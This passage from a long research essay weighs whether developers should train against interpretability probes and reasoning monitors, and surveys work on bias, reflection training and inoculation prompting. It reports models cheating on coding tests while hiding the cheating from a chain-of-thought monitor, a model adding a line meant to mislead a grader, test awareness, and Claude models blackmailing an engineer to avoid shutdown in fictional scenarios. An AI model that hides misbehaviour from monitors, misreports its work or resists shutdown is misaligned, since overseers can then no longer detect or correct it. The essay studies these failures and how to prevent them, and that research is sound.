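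Discarding models that fail the test is expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% pass, so developers need between five and six training runs, on average, to get one they can keep. Real developers also use earlier scores to choose which method to try next, rather than drawing methods at random, so they can end up with a model that suits the test better than it suits their purpose. MacDermott grants this but says that in ordinary machine learning the problem is far milder than the effect of training on the test directly. Beren Millidge, another researcher, has suggested that developers scrutinize a model more the more rounds of fine-tuning it has gone through.

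The result also depends heavily on how many methods work and how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of methods work, and aligned models are just twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, discarding failures raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. A second test as good as the first, with unrelated errors, would raise his 50% to 90%. But if alignment is hard for a reason that affects every method, the methods may all fail together, and the developers will discard model after model without learning much except that their methods are bad.

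This last problem could be serious for the hiring company. If the association dates from the initial training, every version that the engineers fine-tune from the same base model may have it. They could keep discarding versions and never find one in which the probe doesn't detect the association.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, identifies a gap in the argument. Bayes' rule can be written as

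odds after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

Training on a test may ruin the second factor but still improve the first. If a penalty raised the proportion of aligned models from 10% to 60%, developers would do better to train on the test than to discard the models that fail it, even if every model then passed. The reply suggests this could happen early in training, when a model is too weak to fake good values and its values are easy to change. By the end of training, a capable misaligned model might pass whether or not anyone had trained on the test, so holding the test back would have gained little.

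The point is correct but would be hard for developers to act on. Once every model passes the test, they need another measure to find out whether the proportion of aligned models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%. The reply's own advice is to use good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training methods are bad, and then drop those methods.

### What inspection has found

Keeping internals out of training is worthwhile only if inspecting them turns up something useful. In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a method that makes inspection much easier, the natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation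 h and writes a description z. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

reconstruction error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important gives a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. Nothing in the formula requires readable English. To get it, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and they added a KL penalty, a training cost for moving away from the original model's distribution over outputs. The finished descriptions let the second copy recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

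The researchers used the method to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed that Claude took the situation for a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions showed awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. Claude never mentioned any suspicion in the destructive-coding test. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's website.

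The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced the thought. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measured rate of test awareness changed as expected. Steering Claude's activations towards a representation of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they had Claude rewrite test questions to sound like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were within the noise. These checks support comparisons between conditions, but they do not establish exact rates, such as the 26% measured on the programming problems. The choice of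 50 tokens per response was also arbitrary. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the method found awareness less often than Claude openly stated it, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant passage.

The descriptions also include made-up details. One wrongly attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt for a rhyme about a rabbit. A reader can catch that error by looking at the prompt, but can't check statements about the model's reasoning the same way. The researchers therefore give more weight to themes that recur across several tokens, and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

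Even with these faults, the descriptions have led to discoveries that no penalty on activations would have produced. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A developer can correct such data without penalizing activations. If the hiring assistant learned its association in fine-tuning, the company's engineers could likewise look for the recruiters' notes or past decisions that produced it.

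If Anthropic had penalised descriptions that mentioned tests, it could not have interpreted a rate near zero, and it would have known less about how far to trust its other safety tests.

### Penalising written reasoning

An experiment on the chain of thought persuaded many researchers of this view. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), which *The Most Forbidden Technique* discusses at length. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it often cheated, for instance by writing code that returned whatever the tests expected without doing the work. The cheating tended to be explicit in its reasoning. A second language model given that reasoning detected far more of the cheating than one given only the actions.

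The researchers then made the monitor's judgment part of the reward. At first this helped, and the model became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and the monitor stopped detecting it. In a simpler task designed to elicit cheating, the penalty reduced cheating, but the rate stayed fairly high and the monitor did not detect the remaining cases. Both effects that Yudkowsky predicted occurred. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought.

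Josh Levy, commenting on the experiment, pointed out that the training monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions. The model could therefore satisfy the monitor by changing its reasoning, which was probably easier than giving up the cheating. If the monitor had seen everything, honest work might have been easier. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites two later studies that fit this explanation. In one, Anthropic trained a model to plant hidden flaws in code while evading monitors. The model learned to evade a monitor of its final code and a monitor of its reasoning when it faced each alone, but when it faced both, it could not use its reasoning to do better without being caught. In the other, Kaufmann and colleagues found that rewards on the reasoning made it less informative when they conflicted with the rewards on the answer. Their framework predicts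 that the reasoning will not become less informative when the two rewards are unrelated, and will become more informative when they are aligned.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to activations. In Baker's experiment, training tended to preserve cheating because it earned reward, but an association that never surfaces in outputs may not earn any.

Written reasoning also differs from activations as evidence. Anyone can read it without special tools, but it may omit part of what the model computed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has warned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of the text even if nobody had ever trained on that text. Activations cannot be incomplete in that way, because everything that affects the answer has to pass through them, but reading them requires a probe or similar instrument. Training that defeats one instrument may leave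 the information in the activations for another to detect, whereas once a chain of thought stops mentioning the cheating, a reader has nothing more to examine.

Finally, the training pressure can differ. Baker's model received only a reward, with no gradient through the monitor. A gradient makes a probe easier to evade, but one reader of Nanda's essay guessed that a reward could do more damage, because a model that learns to evade one probe by trial and error might learn a method that also works against others. Only experiments with probes can settle this, and their results have varied with the conditions.

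### Training on outputs changes internals too

A critic can object that nobody does or could follow this prohibition, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so training on answers also changes the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) showed this effect with monitors that had no access to the reasoning, and identified two causes. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

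Companies have also exposed the reasoning to graders by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for doing so more than once but credits it with reporting the errors openly. Redwood worries that a developer can let training affect a property it meant to keep out of it, fail to notice, and then be badly misled by its own safety evaluations.

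OpenAI investigated similar accidents of its own. It scored how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls these results moderately strong evidence against serious damage, since they rule out a huge, easily measured effect. A serious effect that the score does not capture is still possible.

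A monitor can also affect training indirectly, because developers who use it to find cheating will usually fix the flaw that allowed the cheating and then train again. Mowshowitz counts any such use of a monitor's findings as pressure, because it removes the kinds of cheating that the monitor detects and leaves the other kinds. Baker and colleagues acknowledged the possibility but had found no evidence of the effect. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's Russian answers and to any data that the hiring company corrects because of its probe. Developers could keep a measure fully informative only by never acting on its results, which would make it useless.

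So a measure can be held out only to a degree. That weakens Mowshowitz's absolute rule more than Kokotajlo's, which requires only one test that is mostly kept out of training. Kinds of pressure also still differ. In MacDermott's example, a developer who discards failing models uses the test five or six times, whereas a penalty in the loss applies it at every training step and directly targets what it measures.

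Activations have so far had some protection from being trained on by accident, because graders do not normally receive them. Companies also have a commercial motive to make a model's reasoning presentable, since users like to read it, but they have no such motive for activations. Nanda thinks the leading companies would add internals to their training systems only for a large benefit, because doing so would be so much trouble. Another participant in the discussion estimated that the work would take a few days. If that is right, the protection could disappear as soon as somebody finds a commercial use for probe penalties.

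### Whether interpretability is ready to be a test

Nanda's remaining objection is that developers may be protecting a test that doesn't yet work. When he wrote *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* in February 2026, he knew of no lie detector he trusted. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and he thought none of their important conclusions depended on it. In his reply to Schoen, he said it had been easier to win the argument for protecting the chain of thought, because written reasoning is easy to read and plainly useful. He thought nobody had shown an important use for model internals other than probes that detect misuse.

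Natural language autoencoders partly address this. Anthropic used them in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one task from the Mythos audit, the model used a programming shortcut that the task forbade and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internal activations indicated that it meant the line to mislead a grader, though it had written nothing about this intention.

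The method is still far from reliable as a pass-or-fail test, though. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a version of Claude that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had the autoencoder, and in fewer than 3% when it had only other tools. Its task was to explain a model already known to behave oddly, which is harder than deciding whether something is wrong. But if a test caught 13% of misaligned models and never failed an aligned one, discarding the failures in MacDermott's example would raise the chance that a model is aligned only from 10% to about 11%.

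Numbers like these support Nanda's doubt, but they add little support for probe penalties. A detector that misses most misaligned models also gives a poor training signal, because it leaves most of the misalignment unpenalised. If detectors improve, they will become more useful for both training and auditing, and developers who train against their only good detector will risk losing a more valuable auditing tool.

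## The view that representing a stereotype is not itself a fault

There is a case that the association the competence probe detects is not a defect, though engineers who want to train against the probe and engineers who want to save it for inspection can agree that it is. Suppose the hiring company also uses its assistant to check recruiters' notes for prejudice. One note calls a candidate from group A "probably not up to the technical side", although the résumé lists ten years of engineering. To flag the remark as prejudice, the assistant has to connect it with an old stereotype about the group. A model without that connection could only treat the remark as one recruiter's low opinion.

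The same knowledge helps a model refuse a request for a bigoted joke, explain why a phrase offends people, or correct a user who repeats a myth. The same is true of representing hostility and deception. A model that could not represent lying could not recognise a fraudulent email, or notice that its own draft answer was misleading.

The argument depends on separating three things a model can do with a stereotype:

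- It represents the stereotype when its activations carry the information that some people think group A incompetent.
- It predicts the stereotype when it expects insulting words because a prejudiced writer is speaking.
- It relies on the stereotype when a candidate's group lowers its own rating of the résumé.

Pretraining rewards a model for representing stereotypes and predicting their use, because some human writing is prejudiced and a model that predicts it well has a lower loss. When a model rates applicants, it treats them unfairly only if it relies on a stereotype. On this view, a probe that activates on group A's names reveals a fault only if the signal it detects affects the rating.

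Prediction and reliance are harder to separate in a language model than in a person, since the assistant's judgement is itself a prediction of what a helpful assistant would write. The associations a model expresses can also depend on the role it is playing. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examined models' attitudes to a Dutch street language with roots in several ethnic groups. One model, Qwen3-30B, gave ratings that ran against the usual stereotypes on five of six attributes. The prompts that told it to answer as a member of the group probably caused this, since its other answers were neutral. The other models showed fairly strong stereotypes on every attribute.

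### When a model overlooks race

A model that loses a sensitive concept can become more biased. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An implicit prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to write "black" or "white" after each, using each colour word once. The matching explicit prompt asked how far the model agreed that one colour word was more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for innocence and guilt. An unbiased model would reject the explicit statements, giving a bias rate near 0%, and pair the words at random in the implicit task, giving a rate near 50%.

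Alignment lowered the explicit rate from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised the implicit rate from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit rate fell to 38.5%. When they told the model to consider "black" and "white" purely as colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as with no instruction. The aligned model seemed to treat the ambiguous words as colours.

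To check this, Sun and colleagues looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted it into a second prompt, which asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. They then calculated

race-blind score = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

averaged over the layers. A positive score means that the activation was read more as a colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ambiguous prompts, 0.189 when the prompt specified colours and −0.345 with names. The base model scored −0.022 on the ambiguous prompts, close to an even balance. The researchers also had the models describe their own activations in words, and on implicit prompts the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model's.

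Sun and colleagues propose that the restraint taught by alignment training is triggered when a model represents "black" and "white" as races, but not when it represents them as colours. To test this, they made the aligned 8B model represent race more strongly, first by replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". The implicit rate fell from 97.3% to 71.2% overall, and from 90% to 57.5% for weapons alone. This steering worked best in early layers and had almost no effect after layer 18.

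Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms, the model's implicit rate was 42.4%, close to the 50% that random pairing would give. Changing only the first 20 layers worked equally well, and also cut the explicit rate from 61.1% to 11.5%. A small drawback was that the model failed to give a definite answer 3.7% of the time, up from 0.7%. That figure was about 17% when the researchers changed all the layers or only the late ones.

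The steering result is cleaner evidence than the fine-tuning result, because many of the fine-tuning examples described discrimination, such as unequal treatment at work, and so taught the model more than the meaning of two words. It is also unclear how much of the implicit bias was racial. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, but English also links the colour black with bad things, and the rate of biased pairings was highest when the prompt specified colours.

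Even on the researchers' own interpretation, the concept that helped was race, not the stereotype about it. The experiment supports the claim that a model may need to represent a group to treat it fairly, but it gives less evidence about whether the model needs to link that group with low competence. If the hiring company's engineers make an edit like Karvonen and Marks's, which moves activations to the midpoint between racial groups, they should test indirect tasks as well as recommendations, in case the edit has also weakened a safeguard.

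### Toxic text in pretraining

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) more directly defends representing the harmful content itself. Developers commonly filter abusive text out of pretraining data. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that alignment training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text without removing them, and they suggest that a model might as well represent toxicity clearly, so that developers can find and suppress it.

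Their reasoning starts from the overlap between directions, which they measure for each concept against its nearest neighbour:

entanglement of concept i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose that toxicity lies along (0.6, 0.8) and medical vocabulary along (1, 0). Their entanglement is 0.6, so every unit of toxicity that steering subtracts also takes away 0.6 units of the medical concept. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, Li and colleagues found that patterns rare in the training data had highly entangled directions, and that adding examples reduced the overlap.

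They then pretrained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same 20 billion or so tokens of filtered web text. They varied the share of added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0 to 25% of the mixture. Toxicity probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan text than in the model with none. The number of highly accurate attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, also grew. This mattered because the researchers steered only the 30 most accurate heads.

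The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one whose data was 10% 4chan. An automated rater scored the toxicity of their writing from 0 to 100 on prompts that included attacks on 13 demographic groups. The loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss indicates damage to its general ability.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
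|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. At a similar loss, though, its toxicity was still lower, at 8.2 under medium steering compared with 19.8 for the clean model under strong steering. The toxic data did little to improve ordinary fine-tuning, and adding more than 10% toxic data made steering less effective.

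These are small models, and the benefit depends on developers carrying out the second step. The improvement in probe accuracy also seems modest compared with that in steering, so a clearer representation may not fully explain why steering improved.

### Later experiments with filtering

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Alignment Pretraining*, where they varied the documents about AI in the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. When documents about misbehaving AI systems were added, making up about 1% of the data, the base model chose the misaligned of two actions 51% of the time, up from 45% without them. After identical post-training, however, that model was less misaligned than the one trained without the extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li's effect may be the reason.

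Their other results support using more selective data. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the base model's rate to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Some schedules that added the misbehaviour documents late in pretraining caused harm that post-training did not undo. But the documents about good behaviour often described an AI that considered the bad action and rejected it, so the most successful training data included the unwanted idea along with a reason not to act on it.

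Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that training on safe text alone worked poorly. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text and, at different points, added refusals and harmful material rewritten to explain the danger. With ordinary sampling, the base models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe. Those models saw neither the refusals nor the harmful subject matter, so the comparison does not show which absence mattered. Adding the new material from the start made harmful text easiest for a linear probe to separate, but adding it after 20 or 60% of training usually gave safer behaviour, so a clear internal representation of harm evidently does not guarantee safe behaviour.

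The strongest contrary result comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the pretraining data and then taught the models to refuse medical questions. Their largest model refused medical questions twice as often as a model trained on all the data, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions, so it did not need medical knowledge to learn what to refuse. Removing whole documents instead produced a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

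Rathi and Radford think their model was separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would not work for toxicity, since toxic writing uses words that also appear in harmless writing. It would not work for the hiring assistant either, because Group A's names and the word "slow" are common in ordinary text, and only their combination in a particular context expresses the stereotype. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, which suggests that a model without the relevant knowledge can refuse a whole subject but cannot make fine distinctions within it, of the kind needed to check recruiters' notes for prejudice.

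### Whether the network keeps the three apart

Representing, predicting and relying on a stereotype are different in principle, but a network could use one direction for all three. Li and colleagues' method suggests that it might, because they located toxicity using text the models read, and steering with what they found changed what the models wrote. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially activating it also pushes the model towards misaligned answers.

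The most detailed evidence concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and averaged its activations to get a direction for each emotion. Although these directions were learned from fictional characters, they also influenced the preferences Claude stated when answering as itself. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as used in chess. Steering with "hostile" while Claude read about an activity lowered the activity's score by an average of 303 points, and steering with "blissful" raised it by 212.

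If stereotypes work the same way, a model that can describe a prejudice can also apply it. A penalty on the competence probe would then punish the model for recognising prejudice as well as for relying on it.

Other findings suggest at least some separation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* also reports distinct representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared models playing eight toxic characters with models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. None of the characters reproduced the misaligned models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values, so portraying a bad character may differ from acquiring its traits. However, the comparison used only outputs and a small sample of characters.

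Toxicity may not have a single direction. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports a failed search for one. Deleting the best simple candidate stopped the model's outright refusals, but the model still did not produce toxic text. The deleted direction apparently helped to trigger refusals, as one would expect from the argument for representing harmful content.

### An experiment that could separate them

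Engineers could test whether the hiring assistant separates recognizing a stereotype from relying on it by building three tasks from the same names and traits. The assistant would flag prejudice in recruiters' notes, continue emails from prejudiced and fair recruiters, and rate résumés itself. For each task, the engineers would then look for the direction that best accounts for the stereotype's role.

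In the résumé task, the assistant gives equal ratings, so the engineers have no examples of it relying on the stereotype. They could look for longer prompts that bring the bias out, as Karvonen and Marks did. If that fails, they could train a copy of the assistant to discriminate, although the copy might learn to do so through a different mechanism.

Researchers who want to separate recognition of a stereotype from reliance on it would need to compare the two directions at every layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions for recognising harm and for refusing overlap heavily in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B but are nearly at right angles in the late ones. An edit that separates recognition from reliance at one layer might therefore damage both at another.

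Suppose that recognition of the stereotype lies along (0.6, 0.8), so that group A's activation of (4, 2) has a recognition score of 4. Two possible directions for reliance give different results when the engineers subtract them:

- If reliance lies along (0.8, −0.6), the edited activation is (2.4, 3.2) and the recognition score is still 4.
- If reliance lies along (1, 0), the edited activation is (0, 2) and the recognition score falls to 1.6.

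The angle between the two directions would not settle the question, since later layers might combine them even if they are separate. The engineers would have to delete each direction in turn and measure the assistant's behaviour. Deleting the reliance direction should close the gap in résumé ratings while leaving the assistant as good as before at flagging prejudiced notes and predicting a prejudiced recruiter's words. Deleting the recognition direction should make it worse at flagging notes without changing the gap. Both results are necessary, since recognition might survive the first deletion only because it is harder to disrupt. The engineers should use new names and traits in the tests and compare each result with the effect of deleting a random direction.

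The two uses could still be separable even if they shared a direction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main emotion directions do not persistently track any one character's feelings, but the model can keep track of who feels what by attending to earlier tokens. A stereotype might likewise have one direction that affects the rating in some contexts but not others. The engineers could test this by blocking attention from the rating to the candidate's name while leaving the note-checking task alone. If the rating gap closed, they could correct that attention path and keep the representation. If neither kind of edit could separate the two uses, stopping the assistant from relying on the stereotype would also make it worse at catching recruiters who do, and the company would have to decide how much of that ability to give up.

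## The view that thoughts should be shaped by training what the model would say

A company may be unable to remove a stereotype from its assistant without making the assistant worse at spotting prejudice. It could instead leave the stereotype in place and change what else the assistant represents while rating a résumé. Engineers would stop the assistant partway through a review, ask it to reflect, and train it on a good answer. They would never use the competence probe in training, so training would not directly reward the assistant for evading it. This approach appeals to developers because they can change a model's internals without training against any tool that reads them.

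The approach relies on evidence from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude's silent reasoning passes through the J-space, whose representations correspond to words the model might say. If so, changing what Claude would say when asked to reflect should also change how it reasons when nobody asks. The researchers tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training. The reflection is counterfactual because nobody requests it in ordinary use and the model never writes it.

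### How the training works

The researchers applied the method to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models:

1. They took ten thousand tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, had the model start each one, and stopped it at a random turn. In some cases it had already done something wrong, in some it had an opportunity to, and others were a random sample.
2. They added a short message asking for reflection, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
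3. They showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The model then wrote two to four paragraphs applying the relevant principles to the task.
4. They deleted the principles, which left only the unfinished task, the question and the reflection.
5. They fine-tuned the model on the result, computing the loss on the reflection alone.

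In one example, the model had silenced a failing test by replacing the code that saves a form with a line that returned "False". The reflection described this as deceptive. In another, the model had found the failing check but had not yet acted, and the reflection questioned the impulse to delete it.

The loss is the usual one for predicting text:

loss = − sum over t of log P(rₜ | c, q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

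Here c is the interrupted task, q is the question and r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the reflection. The formula doesn't reward or penalise the actions in c. But when the model writes the reflection, its attention layers draw on activations it computed while reading the task, so the gradient also reaches the weights that produced those activations. Training can therefore make a reflection about honesty more likely by making the model represent honesty during the task. The model uses the same weights when no question follows, so it may represent honesty then too.

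Reflection training differs from deliberative alignment, an earlier method in which developers train a model on answers written with reference to a set of principles, often along with the reasoning behind the answers. Reflection training never shows the model a corrected version of its work. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because a reflection on the most honest thing to do may describe the right action in some detail.

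### What changed in the model

The researchers tested the trained model on two kinds of dishonesty without asking it to reflect. One benchmark has 27 long transcripts in which an agent has looked for software bugs, failed to find any, and created one by editing the code. The model then takes over and writes a brief progress summary. Another language model grades each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for explicitly presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Most of the improvement came from summaries that admitted the fabrication outright instead of leaving it for a careful reader to work out, as earlier ones had.

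The other benchmark has 100 short role-plays. Each gives the model a professional role and hides a deceptive instruction in the role's description. For example, a legal assistant must exaggerate clients' risks so that they pay larger fees. A user then asks an innocent question. The model scores 1 if it promotes the hidden aim, 0.5 if it neither promotes nor discloses it, and 0 if it refuses and tells the user. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, almost entirely because the model refused and disclosed more often.

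The J-lens showed a matching change inside the model. After the model read a test prompt but before it wrote anything, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent than before training. To test whether these representations affected the answers, the researchers listed the words that had risen most and kept those related to ethics or reflection, which left 176 words for the fabrication benchmark and 63 for the deception benchmark. They then ablated the corresponding directions in both the original and the trained model.

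| Benchmark and model | Normal score | Score with ethical words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, original model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabrication, trained model | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deception, original model | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deception, trained model | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The fabrication result is good evidence that the honest summaries depended on the representations that training had added. Removing the words undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement in the trained model. It did not affect the original model, so the ablation does not simply make any model less honest.

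On the deception benchmark, ablation only partly reversed the improvement from training. The trained model's score rose by 0.18, about half of the 0.33 improvement, but the original model's score also rose by 0.10. The original model seems to have already used some of these representations to resist deceptive instructions. If 0.10 of the trained model's increase would have occurred without the added training, only 0.08 of the improvement depended on what training added. This subtraction is rough, since the two effects may not simply add. The researchers suggest that the rest of the improvement works through J-space words missing from their list, or through changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

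### The same effect in programming

Research on programming agents gives separate evidence that training a model's explanations can change its actions. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempt software problems and then explain how each attempt had gone. They trained it only on the explanations. The share of problems it solved on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, although it wrote no explanations during the test. A standard reinforcement learning method that rewarded successful attempts reached 48.0% after twice as many updates.

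The topic of the explanations also mattered. When Light and colleagues asked the model to explain how it could have solved a problem more directly, its later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens than those of a model trained on ordinary explanations, even though nothing in the training penalised length.

The model wrote these explanations itself, and the researchers warn that training on them can reinforce mistaken accounts or biased assumptions. For example, the hiring company's assistant might mark down a candidate because of a name, then explain that the résumé lacked focus. Training on that explanation would strengthen the prejudice and supply an excuse for it. Anthropic reduced the risk in its experiment by giving the model principles, but the model still decided how to apply them.

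### Related ways to train without a penalty

For developers who have caught a model misbehaving, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends having a language model describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, drawing principles from the descriptions, and training on those principles. The hope is that a principle also covers versions of the same fault that a detector would miss.

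Anthropic did something similar after audits found that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials across three such tests. Training it on about ten thousand examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset a tenth of the size did equally well, even though the assistant in it faced no temptations and instead gave users careful advice about their ethical dilemmas, based on the constitution.

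Training on the advice data also led to better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, so it probably taught more than how to pass the three tests. But Kutasov and colleagues trained directly on the assistant's answers, and they use "reasons" to mean explanations addressed to the user. The experiment shows that explanations improve training on behaviour, though it does not show what happened to any particular internal association.

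The hiring company could use this method too. The principle might be that a name is not evidence of ability, and the training data might show the assistant advising a recruiter who has a bad feeling about a candidate and can't say why. The engineers could use the probe to choose the principle, though this would put some indirect pressure on the probe.

In character training, developers describe the character they want and train the model on text that expresses it, rather than starting from a particular fault. In another of their experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026)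 found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can also change what a model learns from other data. Two models that received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on first.

Inoculation prompting is for training data that contains something developers do not want the model to learn. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began each training example with an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction when they tested the model. For instance, training GPT-4.1 on insecure code can make it express hostile views in unrelated conversations. When every example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but was far less hostile in other conversations.

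Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the bad answers more probable. The loss on an answer is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives it. If the hiring assistant gave a biased rejection a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. If an instruction to mark down group A raised that probability to 0.5, the loss would be 0.7, and training would put less pressure on the assistant's general behaviour to change. The engineers could train on recruiters' biased decisions with an instruction like this, then leave it out when the assistant is deployed.

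The trait can come back, however. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on five sets of harmful advice, using the same malicious-assistant instruction. The models gave misaligned answers to 1.2% of unrelated questions with no instruction, and to 48.1% with the malicious-assistant instruction. Less direct prompts, such as a request for unusual tips, also brought back some of the behaviour.

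Activations were better than the prompts' text at predicting which prompts would do this. Kwon and colleagues measured how similar each prompt's activations were to the average from training. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for a measure based on the meaning of the prompts' text. They have not shown that the similar activations cause the behaviour. Still, a manager's instruction that never mentions race might put an inoculated hiring assistant into a state like the one it was in during training. The engineers would have a better chance of finding such instructions if they could read the assistant's activations.

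### Whether the old tendency remains

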